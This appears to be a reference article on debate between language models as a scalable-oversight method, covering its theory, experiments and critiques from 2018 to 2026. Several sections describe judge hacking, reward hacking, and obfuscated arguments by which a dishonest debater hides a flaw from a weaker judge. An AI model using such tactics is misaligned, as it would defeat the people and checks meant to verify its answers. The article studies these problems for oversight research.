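# Debate as a check on the facts and reasoning of language models, 2018 to 2026

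## What debate between language models is

Debate between language models is a group of methods in which two or more AI systems of the kind behind ChatGPT argue over the answer to a question to expose errors in it. Researchers use the word for two procedures. In judged debate, two models argue and a judge, such as a person or a weaker model, decides which answer or claim is correct. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A vote usually decides the final answer.

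Both procedures address the same problem. People often ask a model a question because they cannot work out the answer themselves, and for the same reason they cannot easily tell whether the model got it right. Fluent prose and a confident explanation are poor guides to whether an answer is correct. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, expected that subtle mistakes and selective use of evidence would become harder to spot as models grew more capable. Scalable oversight is the name for methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. The supervisor may also be a model, and it faces the same problem when, for example, a company has an older, weaker model grade the work of a new one.

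### Two procedures on one question

Suppose that a tenant's lease ends on 30 June and renews for another year unless the tenant gives notice at least 60 days before that date, which means by 1 May. The tenant posted a letter on 28 April, and the landlord received it on 4 May. The tenant met the deadline only if notice counts from posting rather than arrival. Under clause 14 of the forty-page lease, notice takes effect on the day it arrives, so the tenant gave notice too late.

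In a judged debate over whether a tenant gave notice in time, two models have the lease and argue for opposite answers before a judge who has not read it. The first debater argues that the tenant met the 1 May deadline by posting the letter three days earlier. Its opponent quotes clause 14 and adds that the letter arrived on 4 May. The first debater replies that clause 9 allows a tenant to give notice by post. The opponent agrees but says clause 9 covers how a tenant may send notice, not when the notice takes effect. The judge, who now has two short quotations to compare instead of forty pages to search, decides that the notice was too late. The procedure is meant to lead the judge to the right answer, but each debater succeeds if the judge picks its answer. Much of the dispute over judged debate is about whether the winning answer tends to be the right one.

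In a multi-agent debate, three copies of a model read the lease and answer separately. Two work out the deadline, check the date of posting and answer "in time". The third finds clause 14 and answers "too late". Each copy then receives the other two answers and is told to consider them and answer again. The first two check clause 14, find that it governs the case and change their answers, so the vote is unanimous for "too late". There is no judge, and no copy is assigned a side to defend. If the third copy had instead switched to the majority's answer, the discussion would have eliminated the only correct one.

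Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) formalize this second procedure in *Debate or Vote*. It has *N* models and *T* rounds of discussion. Before the discussion, each model *i* answers the question *x* alone, which gives *y*(*i*, 0). In round *t*, model *i* reads its own answer from round *t* − 1 and those of the models it is linked to, then produces *y*(*i*, *t*). After round *T*, a voting function returns the most frequent answer among *y*(1, *T*), …, *y*(*N*, *T*). If *T* = 0, there is no discussion and the procedure is a majority vote, which returns the most frequent answer among independent samples or models. The lease example has *N* = 3 and *T* = 1. A majority vote without discussion would have returned "in time", by two to one.

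The literature does not always distinguish between the two names. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) uses "multi-agent debate" for a set-up in which two models argue "tit for tat" while a third acts as judge and ends the exchange once it identifies a solution. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. For their review, they required at least two AI agents that can present opposing arguments over several rounds on the same task, and they excluded a single model reflecting on its own work.

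The purpose of a debate procedure identifies its type better than its name does. Judged debate is a form of scalable oversight used to test whether a weaker party can check a stronger one, so the judge is weaker than the debaters by design. Multi-agent debate is meant to get a better answer from the participating models, which are often copies of one model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes much the same distinction between debate before a judge and round-robin discussion that ends in a majority vote.

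### Debaters, critics and hidden sources

A debater is a model, or in some experiments a person, that argues for an answer. In many experiments the researchers assign the sides, so one debater must defend an answer it might otherwise reject. Other experiments use a critic, a debater that assesses or attacks another model's proposed answer instead of defending its own. In the lease case, one model would propose "in time" and the critic would respond. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree or disagree with the proposed answer.

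The lease in the judged debate is a hidden source, a text that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. Researchers use hidden sources to imitate the gap in knowledge between a supervisor and a more capable system. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories as hidden sources. The debaters could show the judge short excerpts, and the software marked verified quotations. The judge could therefore trust that the quoted words were in the story, but still had to decide what they proved.

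Debaters can have an advantage over the judge in ability as well as in knowledge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also included tasks in mathematics, logic and other subjects in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so the debaters' advantage was in ability. If the judge in the lease case had all forty pages, the debaters could still help by pointing to clause 14 or catching a mistake in the count of days, but they would no longer supply evidence the judge could not otherwise get. Success with a hidden source therefore shows that debaters can bring evidence to a judge, but not that they can help a judge follow reasoning the judge would otherwise get wrong.

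A model can also have its facts right and reason badly, or the reverse. The content of clause 14 is a matter of fact, while counting back 60 days from 30 June is reasoning. A model that wrongly believed that notice counts from posting could reason correctly from that belief and reach the wrong answer. Another might miscount the days, put the deadline at 20 April, and still give the correct answer, "too late", by luck. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, therefore tested factual accuracy and reasoning with separate sets of tasks. When an experiment scores only the final answer, as many do, a rise in the share of correct answers is weaker evidence about the reasoning behind them.

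### Debate when answering and debate in training

Models can debate each time someone asks a question, as in the lease examples and most multi-agent debate. The user pays for several models and several rounds in the hope of a more reliable answer.

Developers can also use debate during training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned high rewards. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the rewards are based on people's ratings, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when they are based on another model's ratings. In both, if the rater makes systematic mistakes, training favours outputs that exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. In debate, this takes the form of judge hacking, where a debater wins the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

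Debate changes what the rater sees before giving the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model write solutions to mathematics problems and also critique them. A weaker model, which the researchers did not train further, acted as the judge. It read the solution and the critique and gave eight separate verdicts. The share of verdicts in favour of the solution, *r*, became the solution's reward, and the critique received 1 − *r*. With six favourable verdicts out of eight, the solution earned 0.75 and the critique 0.25, before any penalty for length or format. The judge was instructed to assess whether the final answer was correct, so even with a critic, the reasoning affected the reward only through the verdicts.

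After training, a model can state its answer without a debate, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) noted in *AI safety via debate*, the proposal that led to judged debate. The hope is that training against a capable opponent has taught the model to avoid claims that such an opponent could refute.

In many experiments, researchers prompt already trained models to debate. This can show whether a judge decides better with the models' arguments than without them, but not how those arguments would change if training had rewarded the models for winning. Kenton and colleagues (2024) noted this limit in their own experiments, in which they did not train the debaters.

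### Choosing a baseline

An accuracy figure for debate means little without a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines what a gain can show. The first four rows of the table apply to judged debate and the last two to multi-agent debate.

| Baseline | Procedure | What a gain over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One model argues for an assigned answer, right half the time; nobody opposes it | An opponent helps the judge resist an unreliable adviser |
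| Open consultancy | One model argues for the answer it would itself give; nobody opposes it | An opponent adds something to the model's own best attempt |
| Direct answering, source hidden | The judge answers from the question alone | The judge learned something from the debaters |
| Direct answering, source visible | The judge reads the source and answers alone | Hearing a debate beats reading the source |
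| Single answer | One model answers once | Extra answers, discussion or both improve on one attempt |
| Majority vote | Several models or samples answer and the most frequent answer wins | Discussion adds something to counting |

Judged debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge can question a single consultant who argues without an opponent. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones and the model may argue equally well for either. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that each round contained as much argument as a round of debate. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of having an opponent fairly well.

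Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Bad advice can leave a judge less accurate than no advice. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly alone, 60 after consultancy and 68 after debate. Debate beats consultancy by eight questions, but the judge does best alone. Researchers would see this only if they also tested direct answering, in which the judge gets no help from debaters. Open consultancy removes part of the handicap because the consultant argues for the answer it would have given.

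Researchers measure direct answering, in which the judge sees no debate, in several ways. For debates with a hidden source text, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, call a judge without the text naive and a judge with the text expert. Their scores give the two ends of a range, and the naive score also helps to show whether a model already knows the answers from its training data. Elasky and colleagues note that solving a problem is a different task from grading a proposed solution. For debate as a source of rewards, they therefore regard a judge who sees the problem and the proposed answer, but no argument for or against it, as the closest baseline. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate,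 which shows who changed their mind and in which direction.

Comparing multi-agent debate with a single attempt can be misleading. Three models that each answer and then revise twice produce nine answers. If their final vote beats a single answer from one model, the discussion may have helped, or a vote among three answers may be more reliable than one answer. Comparing debate with a majority vote among answers given without discussion separates the two explanations. Early experiments made this comparison inconsistently. For example, Du and colleagues reported a majority vote for their reasoning tasks but not for their factual ones.

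### From 2018 to 2026

Irving and colleagues proposed judged debate in 2018. Barnes and Christiano later described obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. These are false arguments with many steps whose flaw neither debater can find in a feasible time. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues published trials of one-turn and two-turn debates between people over reading-comprehension questions. In 2023 Du and colleagues introduced their version of multi-agent debate, and Michael and colleagues ran longer debates with a hidden source, trying both people and a language model as debaters. In 2024 Khan and colleagues tested language models as debaters before human and model judges, and Kenton and colleagues extended such tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images. Research on multi-agent debate grew quickly. Motger and colleagues included 14 papers from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although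 their last search was in July 2025. Choi and colleagues separated the effect of voting from that of discussion in 2025. In 2026 Elasky and colleagues examined when a critic helps a weak judge, Kenton and colleagues trained models through debate, and Carro and colleagues studied how debate changes the prior beliefs of human and model judges.

Supporters of judged debate argue that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one, so a weak judge who hears both sides can supervise a much stronger system. Critics object that a dishonest debater can spread a flaw through an argument so long that an honest opponent cannot find it. Supporters of multi-agent debate argue that models can correct one another's mistakes by reading and discussing one another's answers. Sceptics reply that the benefit comes from taking a vote among several answers, which requires no discussion.

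## The case that debate lets a weak judge check a strong system

Irving and colleagues proposed judged debate in 2018. Their central claim was that in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, training a model to win debates also trains it to tell the truth.

### The game

The two debaters, Alice and Bob, each state an answer and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge picks the winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither benefits from letting the other mislead the judge. Alice and Bob are not assigned sides, so they may give the same answer, and neither has to defend a falsehood.

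Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debate stays short because it follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, so the judge never hears every consideration for and against each destination. Each debater tries to steer that line to the point where the opponent is weakest.

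A single line is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters play well. The proposal therefore concerns the game's Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would try to tell the truth at every equilibrium, and that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would come close to such an equilibrium. They also hoped that the resulting models would be about as capable as models trained without debate. They wrote that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie is an empirical question for each setting.

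### From P to PSPACE

The theoretical support for the proposal comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length of the question, *n*. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial such as *n*² or *n*³. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one might take far longer. For example, a completed sudoku grid is quick to check but can be slow to fill in. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponentially many steps. PSPACE contains both P and NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than either.

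To see what debate adds, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure *H*, which reads the question *q* and the debate, then answers true or false. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

| Moves before the verdict | When Alice wins under optimal play | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) is true | P |
| Alice makes one | There is an *x* that makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true | NP |
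| Alice makes one, then Bob | There is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true for every *y* | Σ₂P, a class that contains NP |
| Polynomially many, in alternation | There is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂, and so on, that makes *H* true | PSPACE |

Alice makes the "there is" moves, since she needs only one statement that works, and Bob makes the "for every" moves, since her statement must survive every reply he could make. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE is equivalent to an alternating formula of this kind, with polynomially many moves and a polynomial-time *H*. Alice therefore has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is yes.

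Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her count at the midpoint, and she says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The two counts must add up to her false total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob challenges the second. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again challenges the second count. She then claims that one of 12 and 13 is prime and one of 14 and 15. When Bob challenges the last pair, she has to say which number is prime, and she says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules against her, having done a few additions and tested one number. Each halving takes one round, so 16 numbers take four rounds and 2²⁰⁰ numbers take 200.

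The same method works for any long computation. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, Bob chooses the half he disputes, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. A computation of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds.

Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They took the theorem to mean that, at least in principle, such a system would be limited by the ability of the debaters and their trainers rather than by the weakness of the judge.

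### An experiment with handwritten digits

The 2018 paper's one formal experiment used images, not language. Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a neural network, to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, using only four or six inked pixels picked at random. The debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one inked pixel each, and the judge saw only those pixels. A search program, rather than a trained network, chose each debater's moves by simulating 10,000 continuations against the judge before each one.

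In the main version, the liar had to declare a false digit before play began, and the judge chose whichever of the two claimed digits it scored higher. The researchers played one game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any lie succeeded. In a second version, the liar declared nothing and won if the judge's first choice among all ten digits was wrong. The table gives the share of images on which the judge was right, averaged over both orders of play.

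| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, lie not declared | Debate, lie declared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The middle column of results is more comparable to the baseline, because the judge chooses among ten digits in both. Its gain with six pixels is 15 percentage points, about half the gain in the headline version. Declaring the lie helps the honest debater because the liar cannot change its claim once a pixel contradicts it. With four pixels and no declared lie, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that their rules were the cause, because a debater who can reveal only inked pixels cannot show the judge a blank where an 8 would have ink.

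The experiment shows that an honest debater can have the advantage when the judge sees very little, but it cannot show that the advantage carries over to language. The judge had no argument to follow, and the debaters could mislead it only by choosing which true pixels to reveal, whereas a debater using words can also invent a fact or reason badly from a true one. The search program could also test every move on the judge beforehand, so the debaters never had to learn what would persuade it.

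Irving and colleagues also set up a website where people debated in words whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could say anything but could reveal only one pixel. In their illustration, a liar who calls the cat's green eye a blade of grass must explain why there is no green above or below it. They reported that lying was extremely difficult in informal play, and left formal trials to later work.

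### Less work for the honest debater

The judge can easily follow the prime-counting debate, but Bob needs a huge amount of computation to find the lie. To know which half contains it, he needs the true count for each half, and the best method Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps for *n*-bit numbers. With 200-bit numbers, the judge follows 200 rounds while Bob needs about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is out of reach for any existing computer. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation, so this difficulty doesn't arise. Real models have limits, and a liar could exploit them with claims that take little computation to make but a great deal to refute.

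In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, though for a narrower class of problems. In their protocols the honest debater needs only polynomial time, not much more than it would take to solve the problem, and wins even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, while the judge does far less computation than either debater.

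They also modelled the judge differently, treating human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. This change helps to explain why the method needs two debaters. According to the theorem IP = PSPACE, a single untrusted system can prove any true PSPACE claim to a polynomial-time checker without an opponent. The proof works by turning the computation into algebra, which nobody can do to a step that consists of asking a person's opinion. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the single-prover theorem fails once a computation includes such a black box, while the corresponding theorem for debate still holds.

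The simplest of the 2023 protocols for general computations relies on cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described earlier in *Writeup*. The judge or a debater can question a separate copy of a debater that has no memory of the earlier exchange, which makes a false story harder to keep consistent. The judge can also read only selected parts of the debate. One debater writes down every step of its computation, the other names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows no faster than *T* log *T*, and the number of human judgements does not depend on *T*.

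People disagree, so another protocol treats human judgement as partly random. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes one study as methodologically flawed. She has to state the probability that a human rater would agree, say 3/4. If Bob disputes the step, raters look at that study alone, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 3/4. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of *K*, a measure of how far small shifts in individual judgements can move the final answer. The method therefore needs few ratings only when the conclusion does not depend delicately on many small judgements.

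This protocol also fixes a problem that Irving and colleagues had left unsolved. In a computation with random steps, a dishonest Alice could choose every supposedly random outcome in her favour, so that each step looked plausible but the overall result was very improbable. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, Alice states the odds, then each debater supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine the outcome.

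To get this help, Alice, the honest debater, must write out her entire argument in a form that a patient enough person could check from start to finish, which the halving method of 2018 did not require. For a large change to a piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) call this "a significant sacrifice" in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and their protocol is an attempt to do without the full document.

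### How little the judge has to read

A constant number of human judgements could still require a lot of reading. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the bits (0s and 1s) that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They call the smallest sufficient number the problem's debate query complexity.

Their main construction starts from a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Circuits can carry out any computation on inputs of a fixed length. For example, the circuit for (*a* AND *b*) OR *c* outputs 1 when *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, but Alice claims that it outputs 0.

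Alice first writes down a value for every gate. Suppose she writes 0 for both the AND gate and the OR gate. Bob points to the AND gate. The judge reads Alice's value for it, 0, and its two inputs, both 1. An AND gate with those inputs outputs 1, so Alice loses. If she had written the correct value for the AND gate, her 0 for the OR gate would have been the error, and Bob would have pointed there. If she had written the correct value for both, her output would have contradicted her claim. A false output requires at least one wrong gate value, however large the circuit. When Alice's claim is true and she fills in the gates correctly, Bob has no error to point to.

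Bob needs log₂(*s*) bits to name one gate out of *s*. The judge reads those bits, then one bit for the gate's value and two for its inputs, which gives the bound log₂(*s*) + 3. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, a little over a million, the judge reads 20 + 1 + 2 = 23 bits. Doubling the circuit adds one more bit. Alice still has to write more than a million bits, so the protocol reduces only the judge's work.

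The researchers then applied the same method to the judge. In a debate over a PSPACE problem, the polynomial-time judge normally reads the debate and computes a verdict. Here, Alice instead writes out every gate of the circuit that computes the verdict, and Bob points to a fault. If that circuit has *n*^*c* gates for an input of *n* bits, the judge reads *c* log₂(*n*) + 3 bits. They also proved the converse, so the problems that a judge can settle by reading at most a constant multiple of log *n* bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means that the judge may also consult a string of polynomial length that is the same for every input of a given length.

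The theorem doesn't support Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, whatever the complexity of the problem. Twenty is roughly log₂ of a million, which is their lower bound for any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the input. With a verdict circuit of *n*³ gates, their method would need about 63 queries. That is still very little to read, but a human judge has to do more than read. In a dispute over a lease, for example, the judge has to decide what a clause means, whereas the judge in the proof applies the rule for a two-input gate. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computation, as the 2018 theorem did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the bound holds without that assumption and whether real language models show the same pattern.

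### Optimal play and a judge who makes no mistakes

A proof that the honest debater has a winning strategy is useful only if training finds that strategy. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guaranteed this for self-play. They described a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. If one debater then starts lying again, it wins for a while. Training might also only get close to an equilibrium. They hoped that debaters would still be honest near the equilibrium, but conceded that this was "far from a solid argument".

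Chen and colleagues question whether two models will in practice be equally able and whether one of them will be truthful. Self-play addresses the first concern because the same network argues both sides. It helps less with the second, because two copies of a model can share an error that neither will challenge. Equal ability also doesn't help when an argument is obfuscated, meaning that it has a flaw neither debater can find.

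Chen and colleagues also show that a second debater is sometimes unnecessary. If a conclusion rests on many human judgements and would change only if more than a fraction *ε* of them were wrong, a single system can prove it to a judge who spot-checks a number of judgements proportional to 1/*ε*. Debate's theoretical advantage is clearer when one or two wrong judgements could change the conclusion, since spot checks would probably miss them.

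Debate needs a reliable judge because the result can depend on a single decision. A judge who believed that 15 was prime would have given Alice the win in the counting example even though Bob played perfectly, and a capable liar would steer the debate towards a number the judge was wrong about. Irving and colleagues compared debate to AlphaZero, which learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, but the winner in Go is determined by fixed rules rather than by a judge who can make mistakes. They worried that people would judge arguments by what they already believed, and suggested remedies such as a majority vote among several judges. The 2023 protocol allows for raters who disagree, but leaves open what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions. After training models through debate, Kenton and colleagues came to regard judge hacking as the default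 outcome unless the rules restrict the debaters, for instance with word limits.

### Whether debaters can learn to win

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that theoretical work on debate has concentrated on the wrong problem. Most of it analyses a game between debaters who already know how the judge decides. A model in training has to learn this from successive verdicts, and nobody can tell it the true answers, because debate is used when nobody knows them.

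They also doubt that an AI system's main advantage over people will be computational. Even a very capable system is still a computer, so they think it is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones. They think AlphaFold, which seems to solve a problem of that difficulty when it predicts protein structures, has probably learned regularities in the proteins that occur in nature. If they are right, the PSPACE theorem concerns an advantage that models will mostly lack, and the theory should centre on learning instead.

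In their own model, Alice and Bob debate a sequence of *T* questions. For each question, Alice proposes an answer and defends it, and Bob argues against it. Both see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. The researchers count how often Alice's answer is wrong.

Lechner and colleagues' first result is about how to score the debaters. In one example, the same question comes up in every round and Alice has two possible arguments. The first makes the judge declare the true answer whatever Bob replies, while the second can win or lose depending on his reply. If Bob's goal is to minimise his worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good for him, because an opponent who always used the first argument would beat him every time. He may therefore reply badly to the second. There is then a one-in-four chance that Alice opens with the false answer and the second argument, wins, and repeats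 them in every later round, so the expected number of mistakes over *T* rounds is at least *T*/4. If Bob is instead scored by regret, which counts only the losses he could have avoided, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

Even with regret as the score, opposed debaters can do worse than cooperating ones. In a second example, the verdict on one question reveals the true answer whatever the debaters argue. On every other question, the debaters know that the true answer is 0, but Alice has to guess which of two arguments will succeed, so a good opponent beats her half the time. Because she cannot guarantee winning more than half her debates, guessing at random on that first question does not worsen her worst case. Opposed debaters who are optimal by this standard can make *T*/2 mistakes, while cooperating debaters make at most one.

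That contrast is weaker than it looks. If Alice remembered the first verdict on the easy question, she would meet the same worst-case standard and make only one mistake while still competing against Bob. The example therefore shows that a competitive objective can permit failure, not that competition causes it. It is also unclear what reward would train cooperating debaters to minimise the number of wrong answers, since nobody in the model can observe that number. In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because, without an independent test of honesty, the two could collude on consistent lies.

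The result on judge error is harder to dismiss because it applies even when the debaters cooperate. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes when every verdict is correct. If *k* verdicts are wrong, every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels themselves, *k* wrong labels add roughly *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. A judge who is occasionally wrong could therefore cause far more mistakes in debate than in training on labelled answers.

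Defenders of debate do not seem to have answered the objection directly, though earlier work bears on parts of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argued in 2023 that a pre-trained model has already learned a great deal about human judgement and learns more as it trains. They also admitted that their theory may overestimate models' abilities, since its debaters predict human judgements very accurately.

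*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a protocol that should make honest play easier to learn. Alice breaks her claim into parts. Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors in those parts, or he can pick one part to dispute. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from the papers she counted as support, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false report, and repeating the debate raises his chances. Honest play is his best choice whatever Alice does, so he does not need to work out her strategy. The same holds for Alice when her claim is true.

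Li and colleagues say that training is much more stable in games of this kind than in games where the best strategy depends on the opponent's. However, their proofs are about the game rather than the training. The proofs also let both debaters consult the judge's opinions directly, and Lechner and colleagues say a model in training does not have that kind of access.

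## The objection that a false argument can hide its flaw

The theoretical case for debate assumes that an honest debater can show the judge where a false argument goes wrong. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often make this impossible.

### Physics debates between people

Barnes and colleagues used questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two debaters who understood the problem argued before a judge who did not. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.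 They set the target that high because a small gain over a baseline would not have shown that honesty had a systematic advantage.

In the early debates, people exchanged free text, and even able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably pick the right side. The dishonest debater could avoid committing to anything. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the iceberg's density varied. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question.

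The researchers therefore adopted a recursive format, in which each round is about one part of the previous round. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and objects to the other's arguments. A debater can concede an objection or contest it. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. The last round should concern a single narrow claim. The judge decides that round, and its winner wins the debate.

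Short claims are often ambiguous, and dishonest debaters reinterpreted theirs to suit each new challenge. Cross-examination reduced this problem, but the rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore win with a very large argument that contained a small flaw, even when the opponent knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that, as far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had been studying, and they had no remedy.

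### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano called such arguments obfuscated. Suppose one has 1,000 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. Checking 100 different steps raises the chance to 10%, and checking 500 raises it to 50%. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half does not help, because the honest debater has to guess correctly which half contains the error about ten times in a row.

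People can write an argument whose flaw they cannot find themselves, and Barnes and Christiano explain how with an example from logic. To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". If *A* is true, the implication is false. If *A* is false, the implication is true, because in standard logic a false statement implies anything, so the error is *A* itself. Exactly one of the two assertions is false, and nobody who is unsure about *A* can tell which. The debater can then split each assertion in the same way. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

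In a physics debate, the dishonest debater does this less formally. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false ones to make the answer easy to defend.

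Against an obfuscated argument, the honest debater can say only that it probably contains an error somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same of an honest argument with 1,000 true steps, so the two debates look alike to the judge. Checking one random step hardly helps, because the step is certain to be true in the honest argument and 99.9% likely to be true in an obfuscated one with one false step in 1,000. If the judge thinks the two equally likely at first, finding that the step is true raises the probability that the argument is honest from 50% to only about 50.03%. A judge who accepts every argument that nobody has refuted will therefore accept obfuscated ones, but rejecting every argument that might hide an error would mean rejecting honest ones too.

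Honest arguments in the physics debates were long. One already had more than 20 claims when the debaters had followed only one branch to its end. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

The honest debater can answer an argument with a hidden flaw if the judge can learn that any error in the honest argument would have been easy to find. Take RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which would be able to factor the number, and no known method does that in a feasible time. The honest debater can reply that a proof about the test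 is much easier to check than a search for factors, so the failure to find an error is good evidence for the proof but not for the dishonest argument. In physics, however, an expert may distrust an argument only because years of solving problems make its approach feel wrong, and that feeling is hard to justify to a judge.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument only if it was small enough to check, or robust enough that only many errors could make it wrong. In complexity theory terms, this reduced the problems debate could settle from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the set of problems for which a debater can write out a whole proof that can be checked quickly. They believed many important decisions lack such an argument. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer, yet could not write out in a reasonable time an argument that a layperson could verify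 step by step.

There is little evidence on how often a false argument can hide its flaw. Barnes and Christiano linked to example arguments for three physics questions, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes and Christiano found it less clear that the tactic helped in free-text debates, because a dishonest debater already had easier tactics. The examples show that skilled people can construct obfuscated arguments, but not that models trained to win debates would discover the method.

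### Prover-estimator debate

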